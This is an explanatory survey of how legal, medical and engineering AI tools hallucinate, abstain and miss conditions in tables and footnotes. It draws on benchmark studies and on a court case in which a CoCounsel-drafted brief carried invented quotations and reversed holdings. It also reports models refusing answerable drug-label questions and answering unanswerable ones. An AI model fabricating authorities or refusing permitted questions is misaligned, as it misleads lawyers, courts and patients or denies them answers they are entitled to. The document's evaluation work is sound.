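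Zhyrko and colleagues had a language model extract the dates and an ordinary program do the counting. With facts that people had verified, the program matched six of the seven rulings, and the seventh judgment omitted dates the program needed. To test more cases, they made 427 variations by shifting the starting dates, and used small language models. On the cases that both methods answered, the combination of model and program was right 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% for the better of the small models answering directly. But the combination abstained on a third of all cases. If abstentions count as errors, its accuracy was 60.4%, compared with 64.6% for direct answering.

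The most common obstacle was identifying the event that starts the period. In one case, the model extracted a dismissal date that the employee had argued for but the tribunal had rejected. In a contract, it counted 21 days from the date of a letter instead of from the date the agreement took effect. Exact arithmetic cannot correct a wrong starting event, and choosing the right one is sometimes a legal question. When the program finds several possible starting events, it shows the deadline for each instead of choosing one. For the hospital patient, it would show both 31 March, counted from the notice, and 17 April, counted from discharge, so that someone could check which clause applies.

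## Legal research tools and government assistants in use

Commercial legal research tools search, read and cite in one step, and lawyers see only the finished answer. In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues ran the first preregistered test of these tools. They publicly registered their 202 questions before the test, so they could not select questions based on how badly the tools answered them. The exception was a question about abortion restrictions, which they had already tried.

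| Type of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General research | 80 | Should a court dismiss a wrongful death suit against an airline after a plane crash? |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Must employers in the Sixth Circuit accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult? |
| False premise | 22 | Which case shows that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels? |
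| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the majority opinion in a named case? |

Lexis+ AI, from LexisNexis, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, from Thomson Reuters, both search statutes and court decisions. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, searches only articles by the company's own lawyers, so it can't draw on the statutes and decisions themselves. For comparison, the researchers had GPT-4 answer without searching any documents and told it not to hedge unless absolutely necessary.

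They scored every answer by hand as accurate, incomplete (which includes refusals) or hallucinated, using the criteria described earlier. To test these criteria, a fourth grader who had seen only the written instructions scored 48 answers again and reached the same verdict on 85.4% of them. Two graders will sometimes agree by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

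Here, *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The study reports a kappa of 0.77, which is good for legal grading and implies a chance agreement of about 37%. The graders still disagreed on about one answer in seven.

The first three columns below come from the study's preprint, *Legal RAG Hallucinations*. The last is calculated from them and leaves out incomplete answers.

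| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-4, from memory | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated equally often, but Ask Practical Law AI gave far fewer complete answers. When the two Thomson Reuters tools did answer, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. This is a poor result for tools with a database, because GPT-4 had no documents and its instructions discouraged it from abstaining.

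Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and longer answers have more chances to contain a mistake. If both tools made errors at the same rate per word, lengthening the Lexis answers to 350 words would raise their error rate from 21% to about 31%. By this rough estimate, length accounts for less than half the gap between the two tools.

### Where the errors came from

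The tools listed the documents they retrieved, so Magesh and colleagues could compare each wrong answer with its sources and suggest a cause. The table shows the share of each tool's hallucinated answers to which each cause contributed. Some answers had several causes.

| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Inapplicable authority | 38% | 23% | 34% |
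| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with a user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Across all 202 questions, poor retrieval contributed to hallucinations in about 8% of the answers from Lexis and 7% of those from Westlaw. It accounts for a larger share of Lexis's hallucinations mainly because Westlaw hallucinated twice as often. Inapplicable authority contributed to hallucinations in between 6% and 8% of the answers from each tool. Reasoning errors contributed to about 5% for Lexis and 20% for Westlaw, so nearly all of the difference between the tools arose after the search.

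These causes are partly guesswork, because the researchers could see which documents a tool had found but not which passages it had given to the model. Some apparent reasoning errors may therefore have started with a badly chosen passage.

In one retrieval error, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude" to answer a question about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts. The two terms share a word but are unrelated. When asked about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule, the tool cited a case about tax court deadlines, which the study counts as inapplicable authority.

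Westlaw's reasoning errors often involved attributing a statement or action to the wrong party. In a case about the online game *Second Life*, the opinion describes an announcement by the game's owner that it would recognise players' intellectual property, but Westlaw's answer attributed the recognition to the court. Another answer presented a defendant's rejected argument as the ruling of a federal appeals court. Westlaw also gave the opposite of the Supreme Court's holding in *Robers v. United States*, on whether collateral counts as returned loan money. In another answer, the Nebraska Supreme Court was described as having reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which no state court can do.

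The tools handled users' mistakes better. For example, one question was based on the outdated assumption that a six-year time limit applied to certain claims by dismissed whistleblowers. Lexis+ AI answered that Congress had since changed the law and cited the current section.

### Overruled law without a warning

The study's figures exclude Lexis+ AI's use of the overruled *Casey* standard on abortion, described earlier, because it came from a trial run. Ask Practical Law AI made the same mistake, answering that the "undue burden" standard from *Casey* applies to abortion restrictions and citing three Practical Law articles. All three discuss the reversal of *Casey* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), and one has the phrase "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title. However, the passages given to the model may not have included the reversal.

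In another answer, Lexis+ AI presented an overturned California rule as current law. The rule had let police search a car without a warrant for a driver's identity papers, and the answer cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that overturned it. A citator would not flag *Lopez*, so the reader has to open the case to discover the error.

Magesh and colleagues repeatedly saw Westlaw state a rule from an overruled case without citing that case. For example, it correctly explained a doctrine that lets a court hearing a request for an injunction also decide related claims for money, then added an exception with no citation. The wording of the exception appeared only in a Missouri decision among the search results, which the Missouri Supreme Court had overruled on that point.

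They suspect that Westlaw generated the text first, then added citations and left out any case that its citator had marked with a red flag. If so, the error stayed in the text, but the lawyer never saw the red flag that would have warned against relying on it. An answer without a citation looks incomplete at worst. A developer who filters out overruled cases should do so before the model writes, or delete the sentence along with its citation.

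### What the vendors promised

Before the test, a Thomson Reuters executive had said that RAG "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" in Westlaw's tool. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Neither company had published evidence for its claim.

In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, LexisNexis stressed that its tool had beaten its rival's and said that it promised "not perfection" but linked citations free of hallucinations. Jeff Pfeifer, its chief product officer, told Law360, which LexisNexis owns, that the company's own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate (*Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*). He added that a citation without a link is one the tool could not validate. This is useful to know, but it would not expose an error like the one about *Lopez*, which is a real case. LLRX's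 *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* reports that LexisNexis later retitled the web page that had announced "hallucination-free" citations and removed the paragraph containing the phrase.

Thomson Reuters objected that Ask Practical Law AI was not meant for researching statutes and cases. The researchers had tested it first because the company had refused three requests for access to its Westlaw tool. The company granted access only after they released their initial results. When the Westlaw results came out, Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, replied that the company's internal tests showed about 90% accuracy. In those tests, two lawyers graded each answer and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the study had used types of questions that customers rarely ask.

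Both sets of figures could be right for the questions they were based on. Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions and do not present 33% as Westlaw's error rate in daily use. But strange questions cannot explain most of the gap. The strangest were those with false premises, such as the one about stolen sunlight, and accuracy was highest on those. It was lower on the kinds of questions lawyers ask. Without the company's test questions and grades, outsiders cannot compare its 90% with these results.

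### Tests of newer tools

The products have changed a lot since then. In July 2025, Vals AI, a company that tests AI systems, put 200 research questions from large law firms to three specialised tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and to ChatGPT with web search. Lawyers from a US firm answered the same questions using any resource except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians then graded the answers without knowing their source.

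Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) reports accuracy scores of 78% to 81% for the specialised tools and 80% for ChatGPT. The lawyers' accuracy was 71%, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). *VLAIR*'s better-known figure of 69% for lawyers is a weighted score based on accuracy (50%), the quality of the sources (40%) and presentation (10%), on which the AI products scored 74% to 78%. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* compares the 80% accuracy score with the lawyers' 69% weighted score, which overstates the AI products' lead.

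Graders could give partial credit, so an accuracy of 80% does not mean that four in five answers were right. The lawyers gave shorter answers, so they may have lost points for leaving out parts of the reference answer. They got fewer scores of zero than the AI products.

The specialised tools and ChatGPT differed more in their sources than in their accuracy. The specialised tools averaged 76% for citing relevant and valid authorities, compared with 70% for ChatGPT. ChatGPT did better only on questions that needed the latest information, since the specialised tools often search only their own databases. On the one question that required a survey of all fifty states, ChatGPT and the lawyers both answered correctly but cited only a few public sources. Such an answer could count as incomplete under the stricter standard of Magesh and colleagues.

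The scoring also rewards answering from memory, which a system with a closed corpus should not do. ChatGPT sometimes reported that it could not find a judgment or statute but answered anyway, and it received partial points for this. A tool that correctly abstained after failing to find the source could have scored lower.

In other ways the test was easier than real research. Each question came with a note on where to look, such as federal case law, so the tools did not have to work out the jurisdiction. Performance dropped by an average of 14 points on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, though ChatGPT's did not. The choice of participants matters too. Vendors could withdraw before publication, as vLex, which makes Vincent AI, did. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, and at least one participant is a customer of Vals AI.

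In March 2025, Daniel Schwarcz, Sam Manning and colleagues published *AI-Powered Lawyering*, which reports a trial of how people work with tools such as Vincent AI. In the trial, 127 law students completed six assignments, such as writing a legal memo, drafting a contract and analysing a complaint. Each student did two assignments without AI, two with Vincent AI and two with o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model without a legal database (Law Quadrangle, 2025). The researchers assigned the tools at random. In the trial's registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks*, Barry (2024) describes the assignments as typical of a junior lawyer's work.

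LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that Vincent AI and o1-preview both improved the quality of the work on four of six assignments and saved time on nearly all of them. LLRX reports that students with Vincent AI produced about as many hallucinations as students with no AI, while o1-preview introduced some. This suggests that retrieval helps, but it does not show that Vincent AI was free of errors, because the trial measured finished work and students could have corrected mistakes by checking the cited cases before handing it in. The two tools also ran on different models, so retrieval may not explain the whole difference between them.

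None of this covers the products the two largest vendors sell now. LLRX's *Hallucinations by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that Magesh and colleagues tested neither Lexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, nor Westlaw's CoCounsel, released that August. Vals AI's *Vals Legal AI Report* (February 2025) tested an earlier CoCounsel, but only on tasks such as summarising documents and answering questions about them. LexisNexis withdrew Lexis+ AI from that study and said that an upgrade with Protégé had made the analysis "out-of-date and inaccurate" (Artificial Lawyer, *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study*, 2025).

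No independent test of the current CoCounsel or Protégé for general legal research appears to have been published. Thomson Reuters has published its own comparison. Ju, in *Redline comparison for AI legal research at small US law firms*, calls it "objective" and compares CoCounsel with Protégé, Claude, ChatGPT and a Clio product, but Thomson Reuters sells CoCounsel. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) covers a narrower task, AI surveys of state statutes, which LexisNexis advertises as taking minutes instead of the weeks lawyers once needed.

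*From Process to Evidence* (2026) finds that evaluations of legal AI come out slowly and measure different things. The 33% for Westlaw in 2024 is the share of answers that contained hallucinations, while the 80% for other tools in 2025 is an average mark. The two figures also come from different products, questions and grading rules, so they do not show a trend.

Users have continued to report the same kind of error. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) had asked the Westlaw and Lexis tools whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The answer might describe a split between courts and cite a case for the conditions of the defence, but when the defender opened the case, those conditions were not in it. One lawyer's experience cannot establish an error rate, but checking only that the cited case exists would not catch this error.

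### A brief drafted with CoCounsel

In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, described what happened when nobody opened the cases cited in a lawyer's briefs. John Farris had pleaded guilty to drug offences and appealed against an increase in his sentence for playing a leading role. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, filed two briefs. The judges became suspicious when they saw that the main brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results", and their opinion lists what they found next.

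| In the brief | In the source | Check that exposes the error |
|---|---|---|
| A quotation from the sentencing guidelines' commentary that "mere presence" does not make someone a participant | No such sentence | Text search |
| A quotation from *United States v. Washington* about "simply facilitating the offense" | No such sentence | Text search |
| *Washington* reversed an increase like this one | The court upheld the increase | Reading |
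| A quotation from *United States v. Anthony* that the defendant supervised nobody | No such sentence | Text search |
| *Anthony* therefore supports Farris | The court ruled on a counting method, and the defendant had conceded the supervising role | Reading |

All three sources are real. The judges also searched for similar wording elsewhere and found none, so these were not real quotations attributed to the wrong source.

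Howe told the court that a staff member had uploaded documents from the trial court to CoCounsel, which wrote a first draft. Howe then worked on the same file for six hours and prepared the reply brief in the same way. He conceded that AI had produced the three quotations. The opinion contains no account from Thomson Reuters and does not reproduce the original draft, so readers can't tell whether the tool had the text of *Washington* and misread it or never retrieved it. One brief is also too little evidence to estimate how often CoCounsel makes such errors.

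The lawyer's failure is much clearer. Howe admitted that he had not properly reviewed and verified the draft. He had left staff to supervise the tool's work, said he was not familiar with the program, and had never used it in this way for an appeal. Searching three documents for three quotations would have taken minutes. Catching the misstated holdings would have taken more care, but a lawyer who opened *Washington* to look for the missing sentence would probably have noticed that the court had upheld the increase.

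The judges ruled that citing real authorities did not excuse Howe. They also warned that lawyers must understand a tool's risks even when it comes from a trusted provider, and cited the study by Magesh and colleagues. The court denied Howe pay for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. It noted that no court appeared to have dealt with such misconduct by him before. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer to file new briefs.

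### Counting the court cases

More than half of the 2,203 court matters in the public tracker mentioned earlier date from 2026. The increase could reflect more use of AI, closer checking by judges and opponents, or both. The count can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many correct filings lawyers and litigants prepare with AI.

Most of the known incidents seem to involve ordinary chatbots. *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, which counted just over four hundred cases worldwide when it was written, attributes them largely to consumer products rather than legal research platforms. *Farris* is one exception, and *Commit or Abstain?* mentions another from October 2026, in which a person who wrote several court filings admitted taking statements of law from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

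Courts and regulators have mostly responded by making whoever signs a document responsible for checking it. California requires its courts to adopt policies on generative AI that address hallucinations. Its State Bar has proposed a rule requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. Checking only that the authorities exist would not have caught the problem with Howe's citations.

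### Assistants that answer from official guidance

People without a lawyer are more likely to use a government website than Westlaw. GOV.UK Chat, a UK government assistant, answers from the guidance published on GOV.UK, much as Ask Practical Law AI answers from explanations of the law. Guidance explains the law in plain language, but the statute prevails if the two differ. GOV.UK Chat could repeat a page faithfully and still be wrong if the page left out an exception. A link to the statute beside each answer would at least let a user or an adviser look for exceptions.

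As with the commercial tools, an error rate for such an assistant is hard to interpret without the share of questions it declined. A government should also report how many of the declined questions the assistant could have answered from the government's guidance.

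## Medicines and technical standards

Official guidance is mostly prose, but much of the authoritative text in medicine and engineering consists of limits, tables and test methods, so an answer is often a single number. A model can copy that number correctly and still leave out the condition under which it applies.

### Documents made of limits and tables

Two pharmacopoeias can set different limits for the same medicine. For tablets of allopurinol, a gout medicine, the 43rd edition of the United States Pharmacopeia allows 93% to 107% of the labelled amount of the drug, while the 12th edition of the International Pharmacopoeia allows 90% to 110%. *Protocol deviations in medicine quality tests* points out that a tablet with 92% would be substandard under the United States Pharmacopeia but acceptable under the International Pharmacopoeia. A system that answers "at least 90%" therefore has to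 name the pharmacopoeia that sets that limit.

The 2019 monograph on *Rubus parvifolius*, a raspberry species used in Chinese medicine, limits moisture, ash and extractable matter. According to *Ethnopharmacology, phytochemistry, and pharmacology of Rubus parvifolius L (Máoméi)*, it sets no required content for any marker compound, such as ursolic acid. If a user asks how much ursolic acid the herb must contain, a system with access to the whole monograph can answer that the monograph sets no minimum.

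Engineering standards usually separate normative parts, which set requirements, from informative parts, which only explain or give examples. A sentence from an informative annex can look like a requirement when a program extracts it without its heading. *GEMS-RAG* (2026) notes that the meaning of such a standard is spread over section headings, cross-references, tables, figures and captions. *TeleTables* (Ezzakri, Piovesan and colleagues, 2026) collects 2,220 tables from 13 documents by 3GPP, the body that writes mobile network standards. About 76% of the tables contain numerical values, 28% have multi-level headers, and 38% have notes that qualify the values.

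### A correct number without its footnote

One of these 3GPP tables covers phones that connect through satellites. As a satellite moves, the time a signal takes to reach the ground station and return changes. For a low-orbit satellite that relays signals without processing them, the table gives a maximum change of ±93.0 µs/s (millionths of a second per second). The row's label refers to note 2 at the foot of the table, which describes the worst case as a satellite 10° above the horizon, moving towards or away from a phone assumed to be travelling at 1,200 km/h.

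Suppose an engineer asks how fast the delay changes for a phone that is standing still, with the satellite 60° above the horizon. A system replies "93.0 µs/s" and cites the table. The number, unit and column are all correct, but the answer is about twice too high. The signal travels between phone and satellite and between satellite and ground station, once in each direction, so the rate of change is

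$$\frac{2\,(v_p+v_g)}{c}$$

where *v*ₚ and *v*_g are the speeds at which the satellite approaches the phone and the ground station, and *c* is the speed of light. The satellite orbits at 7.56 km/s, 600 km above the ground. If its path passes directly overhead, it approaches a fixed point on the ground at 7.56 × 6371/6971 × cos *e* km/s, where *e* is its angle above the horizon and 6371 km is the Earth's radius.

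At 10° this gives 6.80 km/s for each link. The phone's own movement adds 0.33 km/s, and the formula gives the 93.0 µs/s in the table. If the elevation is 60° at both the phone and the ground station and the phone is stationary, the speed falls to 3.45 km/s for each link and the result to about 46 µs/s.

The full figure is still right for an engineer who needs the worst case under those assumptions. But it is not a requirement, because the table comes from a technical report, which 3GPP publishes as study material, not as a binding specification.

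Test writers can leave out conditions too. *Table Comprehension in Building Codes using Vision Language Models and Domain-Specific Fine-Tuning* (Aqib, Hamza and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about the minimum length of common nails for boards up to 184 mm wide in Canada's building code, and the answer key gives 51 mm. The title of the table in the code restricts that figure to places with wind pressure below 0.8 kilopascals and limited earthquake shaking. A model that answered 51 mm without the restriction would match the key, but a builder in a windier place could not rely on its answer.

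### Tests on medicines

Few tests seem to use a pharmacopoeia. In *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* (2025), a system searched the Chinese Pharmacopoeia and put the ten most relevant entries in the prompt. But the task was to identify the ingredients of traditional medicines, not to apply the pharmacopoeia's limits or its test methods. Other studies use drug labels, regulators' guidance or drug databases instead.

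In the United States, a drug label is a long official document for prescribers. Xiong, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *FDARxBench*, built 17,223 questions from 700 labels, working with reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A language model wrote the questions, and three FDA reviewers rated 50 of them for relevance. Of the 17,223 questions, 9,888 can be answered from one section of a label and 3,400 need two. The other 3,935 have no answer because they ask about a term that does not appear in the label. One of these asks how to monitor BNP, a blood marker of heart failure, in patients taking a drug whose label does not mention BNP.

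Models received either the full label or only the passages the question came from. The first four columns of results give accuracy, and the last two come from the full-label test.

| Model | One section: full label | One section: right passage | Two sections: full label | Two sections: right passages | Two-section questions refused | Unanswerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56% | 79% | 43% | 73% | 17% | 77% |
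| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 78% | 37% | 65% | 34% | 99% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 82% | 42% | 81% | 37% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 78% | 26% | 67% | 18% | 98% |

All four models did much worse with the full label, although it contained the same passages. Needless refusals account for part of the loss. When GPT-5.2 answered from memory, it scored 45% on two-section questions, slightly more than with the label in its prompt. Opus refused less often than GPT-5.2, but it answered 23% of the questions that had no answer.

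The true accuracy is probably higher than these figures. People also graded 19 one-section answers. The automatic grader passed none of the answers they rejected, but it failed a third of those they accepted. Labels also repeat facts in several sections, and a citation to a different section with the same fact counted as wrong.

Accuracy fell as labels got longer and contained more tables. Longer labels tend to have more tables, so the two effects are hard to separate. The researchers had removed superscripts and any tables that did not convert reliably to plain text, so the test provides little evidence about footnotes.

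In a separate test of search alone, the top ten keyword results contained 80% of the needed passages for one-section questions and 88% for two-section questions. Embedding search found 75% and 79%. The test favours keyword search because a model wrote each question from the label's own text, whereas patients and doctors may use different words.

Sorting drugs into categories seems easier. *Leveraging FDA Labeling Documents and Large Language Model* reports an F1 above 90% for a system that used FDA labels to classify drugs by their risk to the liver or heart.

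The FDA has also tested an assistant on its own guidance, which explains the agency's current thinking to drug developers. In *Semantic Search of FDA Guidance Documents Using Generative AI*, Proestel, Jeng and colleagues (2025) loaded 711 documents and asked GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, 112 questions. The assistant cited the right document 89.2% of the time. Three clinical experts judged that 13.4% of the answers contained false information or nothing relevant, and that another 17.0% were incomplete. The grades do not separate false answers from refusals, so they do not show how often the assistant abstained.

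When the answer was in a table, four of nine replies received the lowest grade, compared with one of 26 for yes-or-no questions. The team then looked for the cause of all 15 replies with that grade. Eleven of the failures began before the model wrote anything, eight because the search had returned the wrong document or section and three because the program had misread a table in a PDF. Of the other four replies, three had poor or confusing wording and only one contained an invented statement.

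A correct answer can still cite a poor source. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws 3,772 questions from eight drug databases and weights each citation by the authority of its source. A primary record such as an FDA label counts 1, a curated knowledge base 0.7 and a secondary compilation 0.5. The paper's own system, DrugClaw, averaged 0.918 on this measure, about 0.10 above the next best. When the databases hold no answer, the citation scores reward citing nothing, so an uncited answer invented from memory would earn the same credit as a refusal. DrugClaw also searches the web when its databases are insufficient, so it is not limited to a closed corpus.

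Even a secondary compilation can correct an answer a model gives from memory. LiverTox, a database on drug-induced liver injury, rates the epilepsy medicine phenytoin as A, meaning it is a well-known cause of such injury. In *Development of retrieval-augmented generation–based large language model for drug-induced liver injury*, GPT-4o rated phenytoin D from memory and A with the database.

### Whether medical references support the answers

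General chatbots often cite web pages when they answer medical questions. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such sources support their answers. Its program, SourceCheckup, generates questions like those on medical forums and collects each model's answer and sources. A language model then checks each statement in the answer against the sources.

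In a test of seven models on 800 questions, between 50% and 90% of answers, depending on the model, were not fully supported by their own sources, and the sources sometimes contradicted the answers. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one such statement.

Those two figures suggest that unsupported statements cluster, with several in some answers and few or none in others. If each statement had an independent 30% chance of lacking support, only 17% (0.7⁵) of answers with five statements would be fully supported. More than half of GPT-4o's answers were fully supported, and answers in the test averaged about ten statement–source pairs.

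The results depend on the checker. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, found that GPT-4 agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time. That was higher than the agreement between individual doctors, according to Stanford HAI's *generating medical errors genai and erroneous medical references*. Still, with 12% disagreement, the estimate of 30% could be off by several points. Automatic labels did worse in *Claim-Selective Certification for High-Risk Medical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), where a pharmacist review agreed with them on 73 of 100 items.

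SourceCheckup's figures measure whether the cited sources support the claims, not the quality of the sources. *When fluency outpaces provenance* also discusses a later audit of the references given by five chatbots. The audit used prompts designed to provoke errors, so it does not replicate SourceCheckup's figures for ordinary questions.

### Tests on building and telecommunications standards

Two tests concern fire safety. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation*, questioned models about Hong Kong's fire code without supplying it. Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, built a test from South Korean fire rules and measured search as well as answers. The table compares the best scores in these tests with those in the tests on 3GPP and Canadian tables, leaving out models fine-tuned on 3GPP documents.

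| Test | Needed passages in top ten results | Accuracy with the right text | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean fire rules | 55% | 86% | 67% |
| 3GPP tables | not tested | 93% | 41% |
| Canadian building code tables | not tested | 48% | not tested |
| Hong Kong fire code | not tested | not tested | 90% |

All the accuracy figures except the Canadian one come from multiple-choice questions. The 90% for Hong Kong is from Grok-4, which may have searched the web. Its score fell to 84% when the prompt did not mention Hong Kong.

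Models did much worse when they had to write their own answers about the Hong Kong code. Architects and fire engineers gave five systems average accuracy scores of about 57 to 65 out of 100. The rubric gave 80 points even to an answer that cited a real but irrelevant clause, which is generous when a reader has to rely on the citation. Qiu and colleagues left out 32 of the 100 open questions because the experts' ratings differed too much.

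The Korean test shows how search can miss a cross-reference. One user asked how to measure floor area when deciding whether a storey is "windowless" and therefore subject to extra fire safety requirements. The fire decree compares the area of the openings with the floor area, but it relies on a building decree's definition of floor area, which is measured to the centrelines of the walls. A search for windowless storeys finds the fire decree much more easily than the definition.

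Chae and colleagues added links between documents to the search score. If *S* is a passage's similarity score and *B* a bonus for links from other highly ranked passages, the new score is

$$S+\beta B(1-S)$$

where β sets the weight of the links. With β at 1 and *B* at 0.5, a passage that scores 0.2 rises to 0.6, while one that scores 0.9 rises only to 0.95. The bonus thus mainly helps linked passages whose wording differs from the question. It raised the share of needed passages in the top ten from 49% to 53% for one embedding model and from 54% to 55% for a stronger one.

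They also withheld the linked document and offered "cannot be answered" as an option. GPT-4o chose it 72% of the time and Qwen3-32B 54%. Further pretraining on legal texts made two Qwen models more accurate when they had both documents, but worse at abstaining when one was missing. Developers who train a model on standards should therefore also test it with a necessary clause removed.

*DeepSpecs* (Manvattira, Xu and colleagues, 2025) follows numbered cross-references in 5G standards. A program recognises phrases such as "clause 5.1.6.4 of TS 38.214", looks up that clause, and does the same for any references it contains. Manvattira, Xu and colleagues report better answers than with ordinary RAG. However, after fetching the clauses, the program keeps only those most similar to the question, so it could still drop a condition worded differently from the question.

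A model can also misread a table in its prompt. On the 3GPP tables, Qwen3-32B answered 94.7% of simple lookups correctly, but only 62.5% of questions that combined several criteria. It answered every question on small tables correctly, and 88% of those on large tables. These scores may overstate the model's accuracy, because the developers dropped any basic question that another model could not answer in at least three of four attempts. The main results also have no separate score for tables with footnotes.

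Training on the standards did not make up for a weaker ability to read the table. Ezzakri and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on 3GPP documents, and its score without the table rose from 26% to 58%. With the table, it scored only 65%, while Qwen3-32B, which had no such training, scored 93%.

One question in the Canadian test asks for a house's hot-water use at 11 a.m., which the table lists as 11.9 litres per hour. Two of five small models answered 23.7, the value in the neighbouring cell for 10 a.m., and two answered 0. Fine-tuning on 400 examples corrected three of these four answers and raised the best model's accuracy across the whole test from 42% to 48%.

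The format of a table also affects accuracy. One large model's accuracy on the 3GPP tables was 86% with HTML, the code behind web pages, and 77% with images. The Canadian models did better with images than with text, but another model had produced that text from the images and made errors. Developers should therefore use the publisher's structured files where they exist.

### Checks on numbers, units and clauses

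Standards have fewer conflicting authorities than case law. They contain no dissents, and once the applicable edition is known, it usually gives one value for each situation. Standards still need interpretation, as the experts' disagreements over Hong Kong's fire code suggest. But when a rule sets a limit, a developer can store it as a record with the quantity, number, unit, type of limit (minimum or maximum), conditions and clause. A program can then compare an answer with the record.

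| Check | Example of an error |
|---|---|
| Row and column | 23.7 litres per hour for 11 a.m. |
| Unit | "2500" for a limit of 2500 m² |
| Minimum or maximum | "Nails of at most 51 mm" |
| Notes and title | 93.0 µs/s without note 2 |
| Document and edition | 90% for allopurinol, cited to the United States Pharmacopeia |
| Measured value against limit | A tablet with 92% passes the American standard |

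A court's holding has no such record, so checking it still takes a reader.

The program has to match the row and column headings as well as the number, since 23.7 does appear in the hot-water table. For the satellite table, it can detect that the row refers to note 2 and reject an answer that leaves the note out. To decide whether the note's condition is met, it would also need the phone's speed and the satellite's position.

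These checks work only if the records are accurate. If a program swaps two columns while reading a PDF, the wrong number will pass the check, so a person should compare the most important limits with the official document.

Rounding can also cause an exact match to fail. *TelcoAI* (2026), an assistant for 3GPP standards, prompts its model to present numbers in rounded form. A model that followed this instruction might turn 47.6 µs/s into 48, which the program would reject. A developer can avoid this by having the model quote the exact value beside any rounded one.
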